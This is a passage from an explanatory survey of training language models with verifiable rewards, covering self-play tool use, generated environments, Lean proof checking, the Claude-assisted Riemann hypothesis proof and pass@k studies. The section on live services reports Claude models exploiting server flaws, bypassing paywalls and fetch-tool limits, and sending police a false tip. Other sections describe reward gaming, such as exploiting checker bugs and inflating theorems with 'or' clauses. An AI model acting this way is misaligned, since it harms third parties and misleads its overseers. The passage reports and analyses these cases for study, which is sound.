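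StepFun prepared for this training by building more than 100,000 examples of tool use. It generated sequences of calls, executed them in real environments and kept those that passed fixed checks. Some of its agent rewards come from a model's judgement rather than from execution. One language model scores the answers to search tasks, and another grades research reports against a rubric.

#### Tool-R0

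In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to teach tool use without supplying any tasks. They separately trained two copies of a small language model. The Generator writes a user's request, a list of available tools and a "gold" call, which is its own answer to the request. The Solver is given the request and the list and must produce the same call.

Simple rules check that the gold call uses an available tool, supplies the required inputs and takes its values from the request. The Generator also earns a reward for difficulty. It gets the full amount when the Solver matches the gold call in 25% to 75% of eight attempts, less outside that range, and nothing if the Solver never matches it. The Solver gets partial credit, weighted 0.2 for the tool's name, 0.3 for the input names and 0.5 for the input values. One unnecessary call cuts this score by a fifth.

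After three rounds, the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five tool-use benchmarks had risen from 24.85 to a reported 47.84, although the five separate scores in the paper average 47.3. Training the same model on curated datasets of 4,000 to 210,000 examples gave averages of 43.6 to 46.1. Larger models gained less, with a 3-billion-parameter model rising from 43.97 to 48.50. The smaller models peaked at around the third round, while the 3-billion-parameter model was still improving after five.

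The Generator and Solver needed separate weights. When Acikgoz and colleagues used one network for both roles, the average fell to 30.42. When they froze the Generator so that it could not adapt as the Solver improved, the average was 41.65.

These gains are real, but they don't come from feedback from working tools. The Solver's reward measures agreement with the Generator's answer, and it can be calculated even if the tool doesn't exist. If both copies misunderstand a request in the same way, training reinforces the misunderstanding. Both copies also began as instruction-tuned models, which had already learned from human text and from examples of how to follow requests. Tool-R0 therefore shows that a model can get much better at writing well-formed calls by practising on its own exercises, but checking whether a call has the intended effect requires a working tool.

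### When the model writes the problems and Python supplies the answers

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this weakness by having a Python interpreter produce the answers. It trains a single model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to get the output. The answer is therefore correct even if the proposer is wrong about what its program does.

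Each set of a program, an input and the resulting output can be used to make three kinds of problem. For example, a program might remove duplicates from a list and sort what is left, so that the input [3, 1, 3] gives the output [1, 3].

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce it. Python runs the program on the solver's answer, so [1, 3] would count as well as [3, 1, 3].
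- In induction, it sees half of a set of inputs and outputs, along with a short description, and writes a program. Python tests that program on the whole set, including the half the solver didn't see.

Before accepting a proposal, the system checks that the program runs without error, uses no packages on a list of risky ones, and gives the same output when run twice. The last check keeps the scoring simple but excludes a large class of useful software, because programs that use random numbers usually fail it.

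The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

A problem that the solver gets right one time in eight therefore earns the proposer 0.875, and one it gets right seven times in eight earns 0.125. This pushes the proposer towards problems harder than those solved half the time, which give the most information per verdict. It may also reward problems that the solver gets right only by guessing. Either role loses a point for a badly formatted answer.

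The researchers tested the trained models on human-written coding and mathematics benchmarks not used in training. The table gives average scores before and after.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
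| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

Training on self-written code puzzles produced a broad improvement in the 7-billion-parameter Coder model. Its overall score of 50.4 beat the 48.6 of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. On mathematics alone, however, its average of 39.1 was below those of three models trained on curated maths problems, which scored 41.6, 44.3 and 45.8.

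The "zero data" in the title refers to the problems and answers used in reinforcement learning. The models had already been pretrained on large amounts of human text and code. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. This setup fits the definition of self-improvement in Yang, Xerri and colleagues' *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), which requires the loop to run without continuing human annotation but allows outside tools and checkers.

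The starting model had a large effect on the result. Llama gained only 3.2 points overall, while the two larger Qwen models gained 10 or more. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored lower in mathematics than the 7-billion one, which probably means that the test missed some of what the larger model could do. Some of its 22.8-point gain may therefore come from better use of abilities it already had, although researchers dispute how far this explains the gains from reinforcement learning in general.

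Zhao and colleagues also noticed that the Llama version occasionally wrote worrying passages in its reasoning. Python had checked its answers, but no part of the reward depended on how it reasoned or what aims it expressed.

### Building environments at scale

Short puzzles give a model no practice in navigating a large program or recovering from a failed installation. For that, it needs an environment with files, tools and tests. Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that the supply of such environments increasingly limits agents' progress. They cite press reports that major AI developers were considering spending more than $1 billion a year on these environments.

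A common way to make an environment is to start with a public software repository, which stores a project's code and its history. The next steps are to install the right packages, get the program to run and confirm that the tests work. The StepFun Team trained agents to do this. Their system looks up earlier successful builds for guidance and detects when an agent is repeating itself. It successfully builds an environment about 40% of the time.

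StepFun collected 50,000 verified environments this way, from more than 15,000 repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub and in more than 20 programming languages. If the 40% rate applied throughout, that would have taken about 125,000 attempts. The attempts were useful too, because whether a build works can be checked, and the record of commands and repaired errors became training data. StepFun found that practice in building environments and practice in coding each improved the model's performance at the other.

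The automation reduces the work of preparing each task, but it relies on repositories made by programmers, who chose what the software should do, wrote the code and often wrote the tests that now supply the reward. Their contribution is easy to overlook because they did this for their own purposes, not to label data for a language model. A system that builds another 50,000 environments from GitHub uses more human-generated material, even if no one annotates it.

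*SPADE* goes further and has a model write the environments. The same model plays a designer, which writes each environment as a Python program, and an agent, which acts in it over several turns. The program defines the starting situation, what each action changes and when the agent earns a reward. The designer also writes a hint, and its own reward is

designer's reward = agent's average score with the hint − its average score without it

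If the agent succeeds in six of eight attempts with the hint and two of eight without it, the designer's reward is 0.5. The designer gets no reward for an impossible environment, where the hint doesn't help, or for an easy one, where the agent doesn't need it. The reward is therefore highest for tasks that the agent can do with the hint but not without it.

With a model of about 30 billion parameters, this approach beat the strongest method that used a fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning. But Liu, Yu and colleagues supplied the designer with documents from a large pretraining corpus, and found this human material critical to success. They argue that self-play without such material cannot pose challenges beyond what the model already knows and tends to amplify its errors.

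SPADE also loses some of the independence that makes Python valuable in *Absolute Zero*, because the model writes the rules for what counts as success. Python still executes the code correctly, and the system rejects programs that won't run, but a program can run perfectly and reward the wrong thing. The improvement on outside benchmarks suggests that most of the environments were good enough to learn from, but doesn't prove that any particular one was sound.

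### Why live services are a hazardous place to learn

After a failed attempt in a sandbox, the trainer can delete everything and start again from an identical copy. The trainer can't reset a live website this way, and other people have to deal with whatever the agent did there.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), the AI company Anthropic describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic assessed the real-world impact as minimal.

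During a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026) reports that no one noticed for two months. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

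In four more serious incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning environments, and found no other case as severe. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs in separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, which was its normal practice at the time but no longer is.

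These cases came from testing and internal use, but reinforcement learning could make the same problems worse. An agent that attempts a task involving a police form eight times could file eight false reports. If the reward depends only on whether the agent obtained some data, getting around a paywall counts as a success and becomes more likely next time. Live sites also change between attempts, so one attempt may score better than another because a page loaded or an item came back into stock. The group-relative calculation would wrongly credit the difference to the agent's choices.

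Developers can avoid most of this by training agents on replicas, but the agents then lose contact with the outside world. An agent can learn to fill in the form on a copy of an airline's booking site, but the copy contains only the flights and faults its builders included. Real services also change after training ends. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, caution that learning to use the tools available in training does not show that a model can adapt when those tools change. An agent could therefore master the replica and still fail when the airline redesigns its site.

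## Learning from formal proof checking

Tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive, but a proof can cover all of them. Checking proofs with software probably provides the most reliable reward available for training a model. However, the claim and its proof must both be written in a formal language, and the checker cannot verify that the formal claim matches the intended one.

### What a proof assistant checks

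Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, according to the Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops it. Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs. This is a complete theorem:

```
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that, for any two propositions p and q, if h is a proof that both are true, then "q and p" is true. The part after `:=` is the proof. The second half of h, written h.2, proves q, and the first half, h.1, proves p. Lean confirms that the pair contains a proof of q followed by a proof of p, as the statement requires. If the pair were ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ instead, Lean would reject the theorem because there would be a proof of p where a proof of q is required.

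Long proofs consist of steps about as simple as this one, and a program can check each step without understanding the theorem. In Lean, a small component called the kernel checks the steps. Other parts of Lean help to find proofs, but errors in those parts can't make Lean accept a false theorem, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. Most proofs also build on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that people have contributed.

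The kernel is software, so it can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recalls that people found very few serious ones until 2026, when AI models became good at looking for them. Some Lean users then worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, which would be reward gaming. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this without being asked to. The usual protection is to run several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

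### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, the DeepMind theorem prover that Silver and Sutton use as their example, applies AlphaZero's approach to Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes formal languages as an environment that grounds a system's reasoning. Unlike a chess program, which can always start another game, a prover needs a supply of theorems. AlphaProof started with human proofs, then got most of its theorems by automatic translation. According to DAIR.AI Academy's summary of the paper, a Gemini-based system turned about a million problems in ordinary mathematical language into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then trained on these by reinforcement learning, with Lean checking its proofs.

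Mistakes in translating problems into Lean do less harm than mistakes in an answer key. If the translator writes "at most" where the problem had "less than", AlphaProof gets a different statement to prove, but Lean still checks any proof of it correctly. If that statement is false, no proof will pass, so the attempts waste computer time but don't teach the model an error.

For a particularly hard problem, AlphaProof trains further on variants of the problem that a Gemini model writes. The Gemini model does not change during this training, as Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*.

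AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) described their combined result as the first AI performance at the level of a silver medallist.

Silver and Sutton give figures for AlphaProof of about 100,000 human proofs and 100 million generated ones. The press release for the Nature paper gives 80 million, but it counts translated statements, not proofs (Nature Asia, 2025). Both figures could be right, because one statement can have many proofs and some statements will have none. However, Silver and Sutton's comparison leaves out the million problems that were translated into those statements. People presumably wrote most of these problems, so AlphaProof used considerably more human material than their chapter suggests.

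### Programs that come with proofs

A model that invents its own problems needs a checker that works on new problems. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) used Verus, a tool for proving that programs written in Rust do what they should. A proposer writes a specification, which sets out the permitted inputs and what must be true of the output. A solver then writes a program to meet it, along with any extra proof steps Verus needs, such as a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats.

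The solver makes ten attempts at each specification. It then trains on attempts that Verus accepted, using at most one per specification. The proposer adapts only through its prompt, which contains twelve earlier specifications and an instruction to write a new one at a given difficulty level. The earlier specifications are labelled from "easy" to "impossible" by how often the solver succeeded.

If Verus accepts a program, the program meets its specification for every permitted input, but Verus sometimes rejects a correct program because it can't complete the proof. Group-relative training would make the model less likely to write those correct programs, so Wilf and colleagues trained only on programs that Verus accepted.

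Training started with a 3-billion-parameter model and 274 specifications that ultimately came from human-written problems, but it used no human-written solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

| Benchmark | Prompting with 50 examples | Training on the starting specifications | Adding invented specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus | 24.1 | 34.5 | 65.6 |
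| MBPP | 6.5 | 11.0 | 25.3 |
| HumanEval | 7.2 | 11.0 | 16.2 |

The starting specifications came from Dafny2Verus, so only the other two rows measure performance on new problems. The gains there are still large, although the final model fails on most attempts. The paper's headline improvement of up to 9.6 times comes from a run in which the system practised on the same MBPP problems it was tested on. It scored 36.8%, compared with 3.8% for training without invented specifications. That baseline training had made the model worse, since prompting alone scored 6.5%, so the improvement looks larger than it would if measured against prompting.

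The researchers also trained a version on all the solver's attempts, whether or not Verus accepted them. This cut single-attempt scores roughly in half on all three benchmarks, to 31.8%, 11.3% and 7.8%. Those scores are no better overall than the scores from training on the starting specifications alone, so inventing problems seems to have helped very little without the checker.

The score on Dafny2Verus also rose from 59.5% to 74.3% when the proposer wrote 32,000 specifications per round instead of 4,000. With a fixed total of 1,000 specifications, spreading them over five rounds instead of one raised the score from 21.0% to 42.3%, presumably because the proposer could match later specifications to what the solver had learned.

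### Why invented theorems stop helping

The main *Propose, Solve, Verify* experiment took about a day on one machine. Bailey and colleagues ran self-play for much longer and found that it tends to stall. Lean still checks the proofs correctly, but it cannot check whether the theorems are worth proving.

They set out to solve as many as possible of 3,323 Lean problems, which earlier researchers had translated automatically from human-written mathematics at levels from primary school to university. Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs, took different roles. For each unsolved target, the Conjecturer writes a related but easier theorem. The Solver makes eight attempts at every target and every invented theorem, and Lean checks them. The Guide scores each invented theorem for its relevance to the target and for how cleanly it is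 stated. The Conjecturer's reward is

reward = (1 − s) × g

where s is the share of attempts that succeed and g is the Guide's score, from 0 to 1. A theorem that the Solver proves in two of eight attempts, with a Guide score of 0.8, earns 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Theorems that the Solver never proves earn nothing, nor do the easiest 30% in each round.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets left 1,346 of them unsolved. Self-play with the Guide solved almost 10% of those after 8 million generations. After 6.3 million generations, or about 1,900 per target, it had also solved more targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model nearly 100 times larger. That comparison favours the smaller model, because the larger one had only four attempts at each problem. All these scores come from the problems the system was practising on, so they are weak evidence of how well it would prove other theorems.

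#### How the Conjecturer went wrong

Without the Guide, the Conjecturer learned to make difficult but solvable theorems the easy way, by joining many claims with "or". More than 80% of its theorems eventually had conclusions of this kind, compared with under 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The Solver had more theorems to learn from but solved fewer targets.

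However, the Guide had a modest effect on the final score. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run to estimate where it would level off. The estimates were 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. Refitting the curve to random halves of the data moved the estimate by 1.1%, so the difference is only a little larger than the uncertainty.

Giving the Conjecturer the unsolved targets mattered more. Without the targets or the Guide, it still produced many difficult theorems, but the Solver did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. A Conjecturer that received the targets but did not learn, as in AlphaProof, helped only until the Solver had mastered the kinds of theorem that Conjecturer wrote.

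The Solver can also stop the process. Under one common training method, its attempts became nearly identical, so it proved a given theorem either every time or never. The Conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning.

If the fitted curve is right, even the best version would leave about a third of the targets unsolved. Although it is called "self-play", the system also depended on people. People wrote the original problems, and the researchers tuned the Guide's instructions by reading the system's theorems during a long trial run and marking down the flaws they noticed. The Guide's score is a model's judgment, so the system combines a grounded reward for proofs with an ungrounded one for theorems.

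Others are looking for a more objective measure of a useful theorem. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a proposer when training on its theorem would change the solver's weights in a similar direction to training on a verified proof of a related target. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network. They prove that the set of proved theorems can grow exponentially if the network is well connected and the conjecturer moves through it in a suitably random way. They also propose a measure of diversity to stop the conjecturer from drifting towards contrived theorems. Their result depends on assumptions about the network and the prover, so it shows that a stall is avoidable in principle, but not how a real system would avoid one.

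### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann formulated the Riemann hypothesis about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function equals zero has a real part of ½. If it is true, the number of primes below a given size always stays close to its expected value.

The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to find a proof of the hypothesis, and he made it public on 20 November 2026. It also covers the generalised version for a related family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. He released the proof as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. Alpöge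 said the prose version was about 60,000 pages long and that his earlier figure of over 250,000 was a joke, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

#### What the Lean community checked

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any AI-produced Lean proof, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The Lean and Mathlib communities based their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on these questions and published it the day after the proof.

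The communities had to establish that the formal statement was the right one. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. It amounts to this:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½

Dozens of people then compiled the code and got identical proof files. Alpöge's code could still have redefined a term, so that its final theorem only looked like Mathlib's. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file stating the theorem using only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that the theorem in the proof was the same.

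The last question was whether the proof might exploit a bug in Lean. Several independent checkers, including con-leche, accepted it. They read an exported copy that could not run code, which protected them from anything malicious in the original files. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that this copy took up about 62 gigabytes. Con-leche checked its 1.47 million definitions and theorems in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads. The final theorems rely on no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

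The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof.

#### How much a person contributed

Most of the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt, according to Torres's summary of the news coverage, while Alpöge had guided Claude for months. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that Alpöge's result with Claude, unlike other recent results, seemed to have required Alpöge's expertise.

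Alpöge's announcement supports that view but also gives Claude a large share of the credit. The proof builds on Stepanov's method for an analogous problem, which uses polynomials that equal zero several times at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to these repeated zeros. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for imitating them. Alpöge also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

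The proof also draws on a great deal of published number theory, so it is not an example of learning without human data. Lean was used here to check a finished proof, and the case doesn't show how much Claude had learned from Lean in training. But it does show that a proof checker can correctly assess work that no person could have graded. If human judgement limits what a model can learn, as Silver and Sutton argue, that limit doesn't apply to a reward from Lean.

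#### Certified before anyone understood it

A mathematician who referees a proof usually has to understand it, because written proofs leave out steps that the reader is expected to supply. Lean's kernel can check a proof without insight because it only has to confirm that each step follows the rules. It can therefore confirm that a proof is valid even if nobody can explain why the proof works. One expert told Quanta Magazine, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

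Within hours, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a second proof, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had already been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems in the draft.

Formal checking also made it safe to rewrite Alpöge's proof quickly. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that the shorter version proves the same five theorems and that six checkers accepted it. People have been slower to understand the proof. On 22 November, Rubinstein's guide for human readers, a 265-page working draft written with three AI systems, still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses.

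### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean accepts this without complaint:

```
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 + 3 = 3 := rfl
```

In Lean, ℕ means the natural numbers: 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subtracting one natural number from another must also give a natural number, so Lean returns 0 when the answer would be negative. It therefore evaluates 2 − 3 + 3 as 0 + 3, which is 3. With ℤ, the integers, the same expression equals 2.

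Suppose a translator turns "this shop never makes a loss" into the claim that revenue minus costs is at least 0, with both as natural numbers. Lean will accept a proof of this for any shop, because its subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 whenever the result would be negative. A shop that takes in 2 and spends 3 therefore has a "profit" of 0. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show whether the shop makes a loss.

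The condition s ≠ 1 in the Riemann hypothesis has a similar origin. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function has to return a value for every input, so the statement excludes that point. Without the other exclusion, the statement would be false, because zeta equals zero at −2, whose real part is not ½.

A translation error that makes a statement false is usually noticed because nobody can prove the statement. Bailey and colleagues sampled 5,000 translated problems and used a language model to remove those that translation errors had made impossible to prove. The model classified about a third as unprovable, leaving 3,323. Errors that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If a translation accidentally assumes that a number is both below 5 and above 7, any conclusion follows, and a model in training receives full reward for pointing out the contradiction.

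People therefore still have to read the statement, which takes much less work than reading the proof. The statements in Alpöge's release run to about twenty lines, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through clause by clause. The line about the zeta function came from Mathlib, but those about Dirichlet L-functions were new. Two of the new lines need a strict inequality to exclude zeros with a real part of 0, and would have been false with "at least" in place of "greater than".

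A formal proof may also fail to match the written argument it accompanies. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch between the Lean proof and the written proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Checking the Lean proof therefore could not show that the written argument was sound.

### What else can be formalised

The Lean FRO lists hardware, mathematics and software as uses for formal verification. A chip design is a good candidate because it specifies exactly what each part does with its inputs. Cryptographic protocols, voting systems, the rules of card games and the parts of a tax code that calculate an amount from other amounts are good candidates for the same reason. Formalising a rule that allows "reasonable" expenses is much harder, because someone has to decide what counts as reasonable before Lean can check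 anything.

In the sciences, people can formalise what follows from a theory, but they have to add measurements to the proof as assumptions. An engineer could prove in Lean that a beam will hold a certain load if its steel has a certain strength and the usual equations apply.

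## Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond what the base model could do

Even a perfect checker can only reward what a model tries. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one success is

1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.8%

The other 99.2% of groups contain only failures, so the model learns nothing from them. On average, the trainer would need about 125 groups to get one success. For a problem that the model solves once in a million attempts, it would need about 125,000 groups. This exploration limit means that reinforcement learning can make a rare success common only after the model has produced one by chance.

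AlphaZero could start from random weights because two players who move at random still sometimes produce a winner. A language model with random weights would almost never produce a correct answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain that pretraining makes the search for correct answers feasible, because a base model mostly writes sensible attempts and some of them succeed. They think it also confines the search. An attempt very different from what the base model would write usually makes no sense and earns no reward, so training keeps reinforcing solutions that were already fairly likely.

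A small experiment shows how slowly a model can learn from a checker alone. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter model diagnose faults in AI training runs, with a program awarding partial credit. Sixty steps of reinforcement learning raised its average score on hard problems from 0.309 to 0.325. Training on 1,200 correct answers, supplied by the program that generated the tasks, raised it to 0.828. Reinforcement learning after that added only 0.002. On more than half of the problems where the model still lost marks, it got the same score in all three test attempts, which would leave little to learn from for group-relative training, which compares scores across attempts. Sagtani and Garg used one small model and a deliberately cautious training run, so a longer run might have raised the score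 more.

Practice on easier problems can also raise a model's success rate on a hard problem it has never solved, if what it learns carries over. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in language models.

### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To estimate it, they sampled n attempts, counted the c correct ones and calculated

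pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. If two of ten attempts are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on mathematics problems, and compared them to versions that had been through reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems at 128 attempts. They found the same pattern in coding and in mathematics problems with images.

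A made-up case with two problems shows how a model can become more accurate while solving fewer problems. Before training, the model solves the first problem in 10% of attempts and the second in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average accuracy rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve the first and would have a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model could solve only the first.

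In one experiment, Yue and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as it trained on 2,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
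| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on new ones. Each step used 128 problems, so by step 450 the model had trained on each training problem about 29 times. Some of the lost coverage may therefore come from repetition on a small set. The loss also depended on the training algorithm. Yue and colleagues tried six, and models trained with three of them matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on new problems.

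Yue and colleagues also argued that the base models already contained all of the trained models' reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems in at least one attempt. Its base model solved those 19 and four others. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's written solutions, although the researchers tested this on only two problems.

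Distillation trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger model. Unlike reinforcement learning, it produced a 7-billion-parameter model that beat its base model however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limit on reinforcement learning.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A set of 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time, so a high pass@1024 on AIME might reflect guessing.

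In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They had another language model judge each piece of reasoning several times and checked doubtful cases by hand. By ordinary pass@k, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model caught up with its trained version, as Yue and colleagues had found. By the stricter count, the trained version stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts.

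The advantage was less clear on two easier mathematics benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that the base model could already solve the easier problems or had seen them in pretraining, and that Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers differed too much from the training problems. These explanations are plausible, but they mean the evidence for new mathematical ability comes mainly from one competition and one pair of models.

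Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the reasoning themselves. They found at least one sound solution for five of the six hardest AIME problems that the base model solved. Six problems are too few to rule out a difference of the kind Wen and colleagues measured. But a language model acting as judge might mark down a base model's sound but untidy reasoning.

Programming avoids most of this difficulty, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Wen and colleagues compared a distilled 7-billion-parameter model with AceReason-Nemotron-7B, a version given further reinforcement learning. The trained version solved more problems on most of the six releases of a coding benchmark, even when both models had many attempts. A second trained model, Skywork-OR1, also stayed ahead of its starting model on the latest release, though with many attempts its lead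 came only from the medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had seen base models catch up in coding with other training runs, so the result seems to depend on how developers train the model as well as on the subject.

Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Faulty reasoning still earns full reward when it reaches the right answer by luck. But if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often, it earns a higher average reward, and training makes it more likely. This works only if pretraining has already made the model's sound reasoning more reliable than its faulty reasoning.

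### Longer training and what 20 models gained

Longer training may also help a model surpass its base model. According to Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning can let a model solve some problems its base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. A later version, ProRL v2, trained for 3,000 steps on a mix of problems that included science.

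Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared ProRL v2 and 19 other released models with the models they started from, using physics and mathematics problems. All the starting models already wrote out long reasoning before they answered. This matters because a model has a limited number of tokens for each attempt, and reasoning that runs past the limit scores zero however good it is. Accuracy is therefore

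accuracy = share of attempts finished × share of finished attempts that are right

and a change in accuracy splits into two parts:

finishing = change in share finished × trained model's share right

reliability = starting model's share finished × change in share right

Suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets 50% of those right, for an accuracy of 30%. The trained model finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for an accuracy of 54%. Of the 24-point gain, 18 points come from finishing more attempts (0.3 × 0.6) and 6 from getting more of the finished attempts right (0.6 × 0.1).

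Yang separates out a third part, reach, to measure new abilities. Yang takes the problems for which the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, and measures the trained model's score on them. Reach is that score minus the starting model's score on the problems that the trained model got wrong in all eight attempts.

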